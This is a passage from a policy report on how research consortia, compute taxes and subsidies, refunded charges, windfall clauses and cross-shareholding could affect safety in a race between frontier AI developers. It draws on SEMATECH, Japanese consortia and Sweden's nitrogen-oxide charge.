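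The evidence on SEMATECH's other effects is weak. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership raised profits by 5% to 7% of sales. That is several times the estimated saving on research, so something else probably raised members' profits too. They found no clear effect on investment, and their productivity estimates were too imprecise to be useful. American chip makers recovered after 1987, but a weaker dollar, a trade agreement that limited Japanese competition, and the market's shift from memory chips towards microprocessors may also have helped.

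The most convincing sign of success is that member companies contributed more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. They evidently thought the work was worth the money. This does not show that the public got good value for its share, or that the companies would have started without the subsidy.

### Which Japanese consortia worked

Japan ran enough government-sponsored research consortia to allow a comparison of their designs. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) uses company data for about 145 of the projects that began from 1980 to 1992. The average project had a budget of 9.6 billion yen at 1990 prices. The paper compares members with other research-intensive companies by counting the patents each company applied for in a project's target technologies before, during and after the project. Patents are a poor measure of safety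 research, but they can show whether companies invent more when they work together.

Consortium members did better than non-members. Simple comparisons suggest a large effect, but a stricter one, which allows for lasting differences between companies and projects, puts it at about 5%. The 5% figure is based on American patents, which Japanese companies tended to seek only for their most promising ideas.

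Projects worked better when the members held patents in similar fields and could use each other's results. In one set of estimates, a consortium whose members' patent fields were one standard deviation more similar than average (a typical difference between consortia) produced about 14% more American patents per member. This result held in the strictest test, which compared companies within the same consortium and allowed for how each company did in its other consortia.

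Close rivalry in product markets seems to have had the opposite effect. If research lowers every partner's costs equally, competition forces them to pass much of the saving on to customers, so each partner has less reason to put effort into the project. In the same set of estimates, one standard deviation more overlap between members' products was associated with about 8% fewer patents. But this result was not statistically significant in the strictest test, and its sign was reversed in a smaller sample.

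Frontier AI developers build similar systems by similar methods, so they could learn a lot from one another in a consortium. Their disadvantage is that they sell competing products to the same customers. The Japanese government often brought together companies that were not direct rivals, so the study provides little evidence about partners that compete in almost every market. Rivalry could therefore do more damage among AI developers than it did in Japan.

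Focusing on basic research may reduce this problem. Such research is further from any product, so partners have less to fear from helping a rival. Using survey answers from participating companies, Branstetter and Sakakibara estimate that a consortium whose research was one standard deviation more basic than average produced about a third more patents per member. An AI consortium might therefore start with a topic such as how to detect deception in a model, and leave each developer to build the safeguards for its own products.

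A project's budget had little measurable relationship with its results. Branstetter and Sakakibara infer that who takes part and what they study matter more than how much money a project gets, though they acknowledge that their spending data were imprecise. A government could waste a lot of money by funding a badly chosen group generously.

Companies also seem to have held back results. Until 1990, patents from many projects belonged to the consortium, so a member could not keep the full benefit of a discovery. Members' lead in patenting shrank six to eight years after a typical project began, when many projects were ending, and then jumped. Companies probably waited until the project was over and then patented the discoveries themselves. AI developers could do the same with valuable findings if they had to share everything they learned during a subsidised project. Requiring them to share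 results for a year or two afterwards as well would make waiting less attractive.

*Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), an earlier study by the same economists, found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on research and got more from it. The economists attributed part of the gain to greater spillovers among members. SEMATECH's members seem to have spent less on research, if their spending changed at all. The findings are compatible because, in theory, cooperation can either raise or lower spending.

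### Japan's support for AI developers

Japan subsidises AI developers and encourages them to share what they learn. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and NEDO, a public research funding agency, have run the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, or GENIAC, since February 2024. According to the OECD's *GENIAC* (2026), companies and research groups compete for support in rounds, and the programme pays part of the winners' compute, data and model development costs. Three rounds had ended by March 2026. METI announced a fourth in June, in *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), but did not say how much each project would get.

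Knowledge sharing is one of the programme's three stated purposes, along with compute and data. The programme's website, METI's *GENIAC*, describes a community in which developers exchange information on Slack and attend seminars with experts. Members must pass a screening and consent to take part. Developers can attend every seminar without saying anything that would help a competitor, so the arrangement is much looser than SEMATECH, where engineers from rival companies worked in the same laboratory for months.

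Some recipients have said they plan to share their work. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, won support for AI models that control factory robots. In its press release, *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026), the company promises to share the project's results and findings widely with others developing such models, but it sets no date and does not specify what it will release. Rakuten, selected for the third round, has a plan that is easier to check. According to RCR Wireless' *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative*, it intends to build an open-weight model, which anybody could download and study.

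GENIAC is mainly a capability research programme. Its clearest support for safety is a prize contest category for finding and reducing the risks of generative AI. NEDO (2026) lists awards of 70 million, 50 million and 30 million yen for the top three entries in that category, out of 800 million yen for the whole contest.

METI's announcements describe rounds, projects and recipients, but do not compare recipients with similar companies that received nothing or measure how much developers learned from one another. METI could investigate both by checking whether unsuccessful applicants later built comparable models without help, and by asking recipients which of each other's methods they had used.

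Noetra, a company developing a Japanese AI model for robots and other machines, is a much larger project and closer to a traditional consortium. Its core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The Japanese government may contribute up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, according to Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*. The government has committed 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026 and will decide on the rest based on progress. The three safety prizes together come to less than 0.05% of the 2026 commitment.

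NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Noetra has 44 investors and that its research team is centred on engineers on loan from its core members and other organisations, including the AI company Preferred Networks. They will build one model together, so they have to share more than GENIAC's recipients do. Noetra plans to make its models available to others in stages. Full-scale research began only in July 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

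Noetra's purpose is to make Japan less dependent on American and Chinese AI, not to slow a race. The United States similarly wanted to depend less on Japanese chips. A national consortium of this kind reduces rivalry among its members so that they can compete harder with foreign companies. In an AI race between countries, that could leave everyone less time for safety, even if the members shared all their safety findings with each other.

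A consortium that at first excludes foreign companies can admit them later. In 1988 SEMATECH turned away NEC and an American subsidiary of Hitachi. In 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for larger silicon wafers, and by the early 2000s its successor, International SEMATECH, had eight American members and five foreign ones. But SEMATECH began working with foreign companies only after American chip makers had recovered and it had announced that it would give up the federal subsidy.

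## Taxing or subsidising computing power

Japan's GENIAC programme makes compute cheaper for AI developers, while several American lawmakers want to tax it. Developers need compute for both capability and safety research, so the effect of either policy on a race depends on how they then divide their compute between the two.

### Why compute is a tempting thing to tax

Compute is easier to measure than most of what goes into an AI system, such as training methods, because chips are physical objects and data centres have electricity meters. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can check operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have large amounts of computing power.

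A compute tax would also apply to companies that make no profit. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

American tax law mostly makes compute cheaper. Many states exempt data centres from sales tax or reduce their property taxes, and federal law lets companies deduct the cost of equipment quickly. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. Withdrawing the breaks for data centres would raise the price of compute much as a new tax would.

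### Chips, data centres, training runs and tokens

A tax on chips is simple to collect because the government can charge it once, when a company buys or imports them. But it raises the cost of every later use of the chips, including safety research and weather forecasting. It also favours developers that bought their chips before the tax began.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares taxing the electricity data centres use with taxing the computing time they provide. A tax on purchases of computing time covers both training and everyday use, but a large developer could avoid it by building its own data centre, unless the law also counted internal use. An electricity tax would apply to that data centre too, but it is hard to separate the power used for AI from the power used for other computing.

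A tax on training runs would charge for the arithmetic operations used to train a model. This comes closest to taxing capability research, but a tax on only the final run would miss the many experiments that lead up to it.

A token tax applies when people use a finished model. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers already bill many customers by the token. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge. A 10% tax, for example, would add 10 cents to each dollar of tokens sold. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so a business buying AI to serve other businesses would not pay it. Cloud companies would check the token counts for the government.

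Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as a low risk to innovation and a tax on operations as a high one. The token tax's low risk makes it better suited to raising money than to slowing a race. It could even push compute towards capability research, because it makes serving customers less profitable and leaves research untaxed. But lower sales would also leave developers with less money for research, so the overall effect is uncertain.

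| Tax on | Effect on capability research | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Raises its cost along with all other computing | Chips that developers already own |
| Data-centre electricity | Raises its cost along with all other computing | Rewards efficient chips as much as restraint |
| Data-centre computing time | Raises the cost of both training and use | Developers' own data centres, unless internal use counts |
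| Training runs | Raises its cost directly | Experiments, unless the law includes them |
| Tokens | Only indirect, through lower sales | All training |

### What the proposals are meant to do

Interest in AI taxes grew quickly in 2026, and Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) followed the Vanderbilt survey in October. Few of the proposals have much to do with a race between AI developers. Ramzanali's 34 taxes include ten on data centres and cloud computing, two on chips, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on automation. The rest are taxes on data or general tax reforms. The list has no separate tax on training runs. Ramzanali's stated aims are mainly to raise revenue, make companies pay their fair share, protect communities near data centres, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit concentrated power.

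Legislators have proposed similar measures. Faivre and Cen describe Senator Bernie Sanders' bill for a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would start a public wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly's plan for technology companies to finance support for workers and infrastructure. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI developers impose on others. They suggest taxes on exceptional profits to address the dangers of very large models, which belong under gains sharing. They also argue that where harm is irreversible, a tax should apply early, to development rather than use. By that reasoning, a tax on all data-centre compute, including developers' own, is a better candidate for slowing a race than a token tax.

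Governments could also lower taxes for developers whose systems do well on public tests of safety, which would reward careful work directly. But companies could learn to pass the tests while doing little to reduce the underlying risk.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

A tax on all compute makes safety research more expensive too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the consequences, with each developer buying compute and dividing it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the prize equals its share of all developers' performance, so one with twice the performance of its only rival has a two-thirds chance. A disaster destroys the prize and causes every developer a further loss.

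Performance *p* and safety *s* depend on compute as follows:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute that a developer spends on performance and safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive it is at each. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Safety, *s*, is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

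If compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both amounts, *s* changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and *s* starts at 4. With θ at 0.5, *s* rises to about 4.8 and the chance of avoiding a disaster goes from 80% to 83%. With θ at 1.5, *s* falls to about 3.4 and the chance drops to 77%. The developer puts twice as much into safety in both cases, but in the second the danger from its system grows by more than the extra safety research can offset.

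When developers are identical and pay the same price for compute, Jensen and colleagues find that raising that price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, a compute tax makes a disaster more likely. They could not solve the model algebraically, so they used a computer to test this and their other findings across many parameter settings.

Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite one study in which larger language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates. That is weak evidence about systems much more capable than the chatbots of the time. A government trying to improve safety would therefore be guessing whether θ is high, which favours taxing all compute, or low, which favours subsidising it.

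### Why a small subsidy can do harm

A government could also subsidise a single developer. If θ is not too low, a small discount for one of two equal developers makes a disaster more likely, but a large enough discount makes it very unlikely.

The formula for winning helps to explain why. If a developer's chance of winning is *q*, improving its performance by 1% raises that chance by about *q*(1 − *q*) percentage points. This is 0.25 points for a developer with a 50% chance, 0.24 with 60%, 0.09 with 90% and 0.01 with 99%. A subsidy that lifts a developer from 50% to 60% therefore hardly reduces its reward for speed, and gives it more compute to race with. Its rival expects less from a safe outcome and has more reason to cut corners. But a developer with a 99% chance has almost nothing to gain from more speed, and can put its subsidised compute into safety.

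This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. A developer that wanted better AI for its own sake, or could earn more from a better system, would keep improving performance after its rivals had given up. The government would also have to pay for an overwhelming lead and accept a near-monopoly.

Jensen and colleagues also ask which developer should get a more modest subsidy, such as compute at half price. If one developer is better at turning compute into performance and either could cause a disaster, the answer depends on θ:

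- At low values, it is safer to help the weaker developer, because a wide gap would push it to cut corners.
- At higher values, it is safer to help the stronger one, because a longer lead relieves some of the pressure on it.
- At the highest values in their example, it is safest to help neither.

Subsidising the more careful developer can also backfire. If being careful means believing that safety is hard to achieve, subsidising that developer is reliably better only when its rival thinks safety is far easier and only the winner can cause a disaster. If being careful means expecting a disaster to be more harmful, it is often better to subsidise the careless developer. The subsidy takes some pressure off the careless developer, while the careful one gives up less safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues do not consider developers that value safety for its own sake.

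### Public compute grants

GENIAC supports many developers at once, so it resembles a general cut in the price of compute. In the model, such a cut improves safety only if safety research keeps pace with performance. A grant to one frontier developer would resemble the small subsidy, because frontier developers already spend so much on compute that few governments could afford to put one far ahead.

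Governments also give compute to researchers outside the race. The United States' National AI Research Resource, launched as a pilot in 2024, mainly serves academics, and Britain's Alignment Project offers cloud-computing credits for alignment research. The model does not cover these researchers, who are not competing for the prize. Giving them compute supports safety research without directly helping a developer build its next AI system, though some of their findings may help developers improve performance.

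Reserving a developer's grant for safety does not guarantee more safety research. Suppose a developer uses 50 units of its own compute for safety and receives a grant of 30 more. It can spend the whole grant on safety, cut its own contribution to 20 and move the other 30 to capability research. Auditors would find nothing wrong with how the grant was spent, but the public would have paid for capability research. The government could prevent this by requiring the developer to keep its own contribution at 50. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying a broader bargain, in which developers commit to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute.

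### The tax base shrinks as training improves

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose training a model takes $600 million of compute and the government taxes it at 10%, or $60 million. A year later, another developer could reach the same capability with $100 million of compute and pay $10 million in tax. After two years, the tax would be less than $2 million. To keep it at $60 million, the government would have to raise the rate to 60% after one year and 360% after two.

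The leading developer's tax bill will not necessarily fall, because it will probably use the computing power it saves to train a better model. The tax becomes less effective mainly against developers behind the leader, which can match last year's best models while paying almost no tax.

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest this problem is serious. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. If efficiency grew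 sixfold a year, it would cancel out that tenfold reduction in about 15 months.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, the $60 million charge would still be about $32 million after a year. But many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so small experiments may understate progress at the frontier (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

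A tax on only one stage of training would also be easy to avoid. Models first learn to predict text (pretraining), then practise tasks and receive rewards for good results (reinforcement learning). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A tax on pretraining alone could have the same effect.

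Even a tax on every stage of training could speed up the search for better algorithms, because each improvement would reduce the tax a developer owes. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns of a "software overhang" if rules delay training runs while research on algorithms continues. Unused discoveries would accumulate, and capabilities could jump when training resumes. To avoid this, a tax would have to cover all the compute that developers use for capability research, including small experiments and the AI agents that help run them.

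### Sweden's refunded charge on nitrogen oxides

A government can return the money from a charge to those who pay it. Since 1992 Sweden has charged large combustion plants for emitting nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain, and returned nearly all the money to them. The rate was 40 kronor per kilogram until 2008, when the government raised it to 50. Each plant pays according to how much it emits, but its refund depends on how much useful energy it produces.

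In 1992 the plants emitted about 0.41 kilograms per megawatt-hour on average, so the refund was about 16 kronor per megawatt-hour. For each megawatt-hour, a plant that emitted 0.3 kilograms paid 12 kronor and gained 4 after the refund, while one that emitted 0.6 kilograms paid 24 and lost 8. Plants could profit by being cleaner than average, and the industry as a whole lost almost nothing.

Sweden refunded the money because it could not charge every plant. Measuring emissions continuously was too expensive for small plants, so the charge at first covered only those that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year. Without refunds, large plants might have lost business to small ones that paid nothing. Sweden lowered the threshold to 40 gigawatt-hours in 1996 and 25 in 1997. A plant that did not measure its emissions paid for an assumed amount, which was high enough to make measuring worthwhile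 for most plants.

Emissions per unit of energy fell by about 40% in the first decade. Total emissions fell much less, because the charge came to cover more plants and they produced more energy. In a 2005 study of 114 plants, Lena Höglund Isaksson found that many of the reductions had cost little or nothing. The charge was not the only cause of the reductions, since many plants also had to meet individual emission limits. But some plants had begun to cut emissions before 1992, in anticipation of the charge, and comparisons that start in that year miss those cuts.

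The Swedish refund gives plants a reason not to help each other. If one plant teaches another to burn fuel more cleanly, total payments fall, and so does the first plant's refund. The loss from helping one plant is tiny when there are hundreds, but it would matter in a scheme with only three or four AI developers.

### A refunded charge for AI developers

An AI version could avoid this problem by placing a charge on the compute developers use for capability research and refunding the money to them in proportion to the safety research they share. No government has tried this. The table shows an invented example with three developers and a charge of 5%.

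| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for capability research | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Charge at 5% | $300 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| Spending on shared safety research | $200 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Refund | $200 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Net result | −$100 million | +$50 million | +$50 million |
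| Refund from one more dollar of shared safety research | 60 cents | 60 cents | 80 cents |

The main attraction is that A would pay only 40 cents for an extra dollar of shared safety research (last row), and the government would pay nothing. That is a 60% discount, compared with 25% under the proposed tax credit. The discount comes out of B's and C's refunds, which gives them a reason to share more as well.

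However, the rate has to stay low. At 10%, A would get a refund of $1.20 for each extra dollar it spent on shared research, so it could make money by running worthless experiments and publishing them.

The charge is also weaker because there are so few developers. If A uses another dollar of compute for capability research, it pays 5 cents but gets 2 cents back, because it receives 40% of all refunds, so its real rate is 3%. Refunds weakened the Swedish charge less, since no plant received anything like 40% of them.

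The two-firm game shows why refunds to a careful rival are useful. Suppose a Fast firm pays 25, which goes to its rival if the rival is Careful. If both firms are Fast, each gets its own money back. A firm then earns more by being Careful, whether its rival is Fast (43 instead of 40) or Careful (50 instead of 47). Both firms choose Careful, as they did under the ordinary charge of 25, but a firm that is careful alone now gets 43 instead of 18.

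A 5% charge is far too small to have this effect. In that game, the charge has to exceed 22% of the prize, or $22 billion if winning were worth $100 billion. A pays $300 million. A developer in A's position would probably treat the charge as a cost of doing business. Faivre and Cen describe this as a general weakness of taxes on harmful conduct. A low charge could pay for a lot of shared safety research, but would do little to slow developers down.

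### Measuring what developers use compute for

A charge of this kind requires the government to know how each developer uses its compute. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a system of audited reports that could supply much of this information. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe it in four steps:

1. The developer logs every job on its chips, with the computing time, the type of chip, who ran the job and what code or data it used.
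2. It converts the time on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability research and other uses. AI systems and people do the sorting together.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An independent auditor checks the report.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a racing developer uses 66% of its compute for capability research (including the customer traffic it later trains on), 4% for other research and 19% for serving customers. In a second example, the developer has changed these shares to 20% for capability research, 11% for other research and 51% for serving customers.

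Developers would have strong reasons to cheat. They could hide chips, do research on somebody else's computers, or describe capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not withstand such pressure, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for the charge, but the error could be much too large for the refund. If the 6% refers to total compute, it is more than the 4% that the racing developer uses for other research.

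The charge and the refund should also define research differently. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. Dean and Larsen likewise include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. A broad definition like this makes a charge harder to avoid, but it would also tax some useful safety research, so developers might drop projects that serve both purposes. For refunds, a strict definition of safety research is better, because a loose one would let developers claim money for capability research relabelled as safety research.

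Compute is also a poor measure of how useful safety research is. Sweden bases its refunds on energy, which customers want and meters can measure. A developer refunded for safety compute would receive more for solving a problem with a million hours of computing than with a thousand. The audits also would not show whether rivals could use the results. Requiring developers to publish all their code and results would help with that but, as with a tax credit, would do little to prevent padding.

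The same reports could support a cap instead of a charge. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. A cap is the more reliable way to slow developers down because it fixes the amount of research. A charge fixes only the price, and nobody knows how developers would respond to a given price when winning is worth so much. However, a charge would let a developer with an especially valuable project pay to continue.

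Governments could delay either measure until the danger was clearer. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds in advance for risky kinds of automated AI research, and waiting until developers cross them before offering incentives to move resources elsewhere.

### Slowing AI or raising money

Gordon and Patel, two economists at the Tax Policy Center, argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on AI cannot both slow AI and raise a lot of money. The tax would slow AI only if developers responded by using much less compute, and then there would be little left to tax. They add that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient, and recommend taxing income from capital more effectively instead.

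This is a good argument against relying on a compute tax to support displaced workers. It is a weaker argument against a corrective tax, such as the charge on Fast firms in the two-firm game, because a corrective tax succeeds when no firm has to pay it.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, raises four objections. In two of them, ITIF says it expects no mass unemployment and sees little danger to the tax base. Even if it is right about both, a charge on computing power might still make a race between AI developers safer. A third objection, that investment would move abroad, applies to almost any measure that one country takes alone.

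ITIF's remaining objection is that a compute tax would make AI more expensive and slow productivity growth. This is a strong objection to a tax on all compute, which would raise costs for companies that use AI to develop drugs or detect fraud. A charge on capability research alone would leave those uses untaxed, and could make them cheaper if developers moved chips from research to customers. But it would delay better models and any benefits they might bring. The delay is worth accepting only if the charge reduces risk enough, and Jensen and colleagues' model shows that even the direction of the effect on risk can be uncertain.

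Gordon and Patel's argument still partly applies to a refunded charge, even though the charge is not meant to raise money for the government. If the three developers in the example halved their capability research, the money available for refunds would fall from $500 million to $250 million, and A's refund for an extra dollar of shared safety research would fall from 60 cents to 30. The more the charge slowed the race, the less developers would receive for sharing, unless the government raised the rate or added its own money.

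## Making rivals share gains and losses

Refunds from a charge on compute would pass a little money from one developer to another. Contracts, taxes or share ownership could make developers share much more of each other's gains and losses. A developer that will share in a rival's success has less reason to rush, and one that will pay for a rival's accident has a reason to help prevent it. *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* (2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2017 that developers have less motive to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose.

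As in the two-firm game, a payment leaves the losers better off only if it goes to them rather than to the public.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits so large that no company could earn them without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. The share rises with a company's annual profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The dollar figures below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion.

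| Annual profit as a share of world product | In dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits. For a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of such profits, they estimate an expected cost of about $650 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (Discounting at the 10% they mention gives closer to $1 billion.) Companies might therefore sign early, while the expected cost is low and nobody knows who will win.

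These rates are too low to do much about a race. In the two-firm game, the winner had to give its rival about 41% of the prize before caution became the better strategy. Under this schedule, a company would give away that much only if it earned more than a third of world output. The money would also go to humanity broadly, for example to retrain people who had lost their jobs, rather than to rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with unemployment, inequality and political stability.

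A payment to the public can still make a race safer if the losers care about what it buys. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such payments to the model of enmity described earlier. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader has a head start of 0.3, and the winner must give away half the prize. If the companies place no value on the donations, the leader can still maintain a safety level of only 0.3. The level rises to 0.45 if they value a donated dollar half as much as one of their own, and to 0.6 if they value the two equally.

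Companies can gain from signing. With two companies whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the middle assumption about donations, the clause raises the average chance of a safe outcome from 33% to 48%. Each company's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.24 of the prize, counting the value it places on the donations. Companies in the model gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. But a real company's investors may care very little about a rival's charitable giving, in which case the clause would have almost no effect on speed.

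A company that signed alone would be promising money while its rivals promised nothing, so the paper suggests a contract that takes effect only if every competitor joins. Making sure that the winner pays is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company could hide profits through its accounting or refuse to pay, and a company earning trillions would be difficult to sue.

OpenAI's history shows that a company can withdraw a promise to share its profits. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns and promised any profits above the caps to its nonprofit parent, for the public's benefit. It removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025, before it had made any profits for them to limit. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns to protect OpenAI's charitable mission, the nonprofit instead received a 26% stake, then worth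 about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group points out that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed.

### Windfall taxes

A windfall profits tax, which Ramzanali's survey includes, would collect the money by law, even from companies that would never sign a clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs only the companies' consent and can send money abroad more easily than a national tax.

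Suppose the leading developer would earn $300 billion a year and the runner-up $100 billion. A 50% tax on profits above $100 billion would leave the leader with $200 billion, halving the gap. The runner-up would still have $100 billion, so it would fear losing as much as before, but both would have less to gain by rushing. Judging by Gan's model, a profit tax can slow a race only if it falls on the gains from being first rather than on all profits.

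The main American precedent, the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of 1980, measured windfalls badly because it taxed the price of each barrel above a base price rather than profits. A 2006 report by the Congressional Research Service found that the tax had raised about $80 billion before deductions, against a forecast of $393 billion, largely because oil prices fell. The tax may also have reduced domestic production by 1% to 8%. AI has no standard unit with a world price, so officials would have to separate a windfall from an ordinary return on very risky investment. Developers would also have to believe that Congress would keep the tax until the profits arrived, perhaps many years later.

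### Owning part of a rival

Rivals can share gains without a new law by owning shares in each other, an arrangement called cross-shareholding. Some AI companies already own part of a competitor, so they gain when it succeeds. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no votes and no board seat, according to court filings reported by The New York Times in March 2025. After OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft, which also develops its own models, held about 27% of the company.

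Stakes of this size are too small to stop the race in the two-firm game. If a firm switches to Fast against a Careful rival, it gains 22 and the rival loses 32. A firm that owns 14% of the rival bears about 4.5 of that loss, so it still gains about 17.5 by racing. Staying Careful would be the better choice only if it owned more than 69% of the rival, which amounts to a takeover. Gains sharing works at 41% because the winner also gives up part of its own profit. A firm that sells its own shares doesn't get this effect, because managers who want a higher share price still want to win. Google's stake therefore gives Google some reason to compete less aggressively with Anthropic, but gives Anthropic no reason to do the same.

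An outside investor can also own shares in several competitors. In the game, an investor with equal stakes in both firms would want both to be Careful, because together they earn 100 that way and only 90 if one races. Economists disagree sharply about whether managers act on such wishes.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu started the dispute with a 2018 study of American airlines. They estimated that common ownership by large investors made tickets 3% to 7% more expensive on the average route. But their measure combined investors' stakes with each airline's share of the route, and market shares can be linked to prices for other reasons. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the evidence in 2022 and concluded that market shares, not ownership, explained the result. In a 2021 study of breakfast cereals, Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson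 found that prices were more consistent with each company maximising its own profits than with companies taking their shareholders' other holdings into account.

A study of drug start-ups is closer to the AI case because it concerns research. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor reported in 2023 that venture capital firms with stakes in competing start-ups held back projects at those that had fallen behind and withheld funding from them. Venture capitalists often sit on the boards of the companies they fund, which gives them much more influence than a passive fund or an investor without votes. Giving investors that influence over AI developers might slow a race, but they could also discourage the companies from competing on price.

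### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help it instead, which goes further than sharing profits. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to agreements in each case. A careful leader could then slow down with less risk of being overtaken, because it would have one fewer competitor. OpenAI would get nothing in return unless the agreement gave it a share of the results.

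The promise is still in writing. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the terms for the restructuring, requires the for-profit company to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that the company use those principles, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and that it would have to be there to be legally binding.

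OpenAI has since put more emphasis on other principles. In April, Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles* without repeating the promise. He wrote that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles guided its work, though its website still carried the charter. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) called on OpenAI to state in its first annual report whether the promise stands and how it would carry it out.

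A rival could not safely rely on such a promise. The trigger is also better suited to a race with one clear leader. If three developers each had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, the charter would not settle which of them OpenAI should help, or who decides whether a project is "value-aligned".

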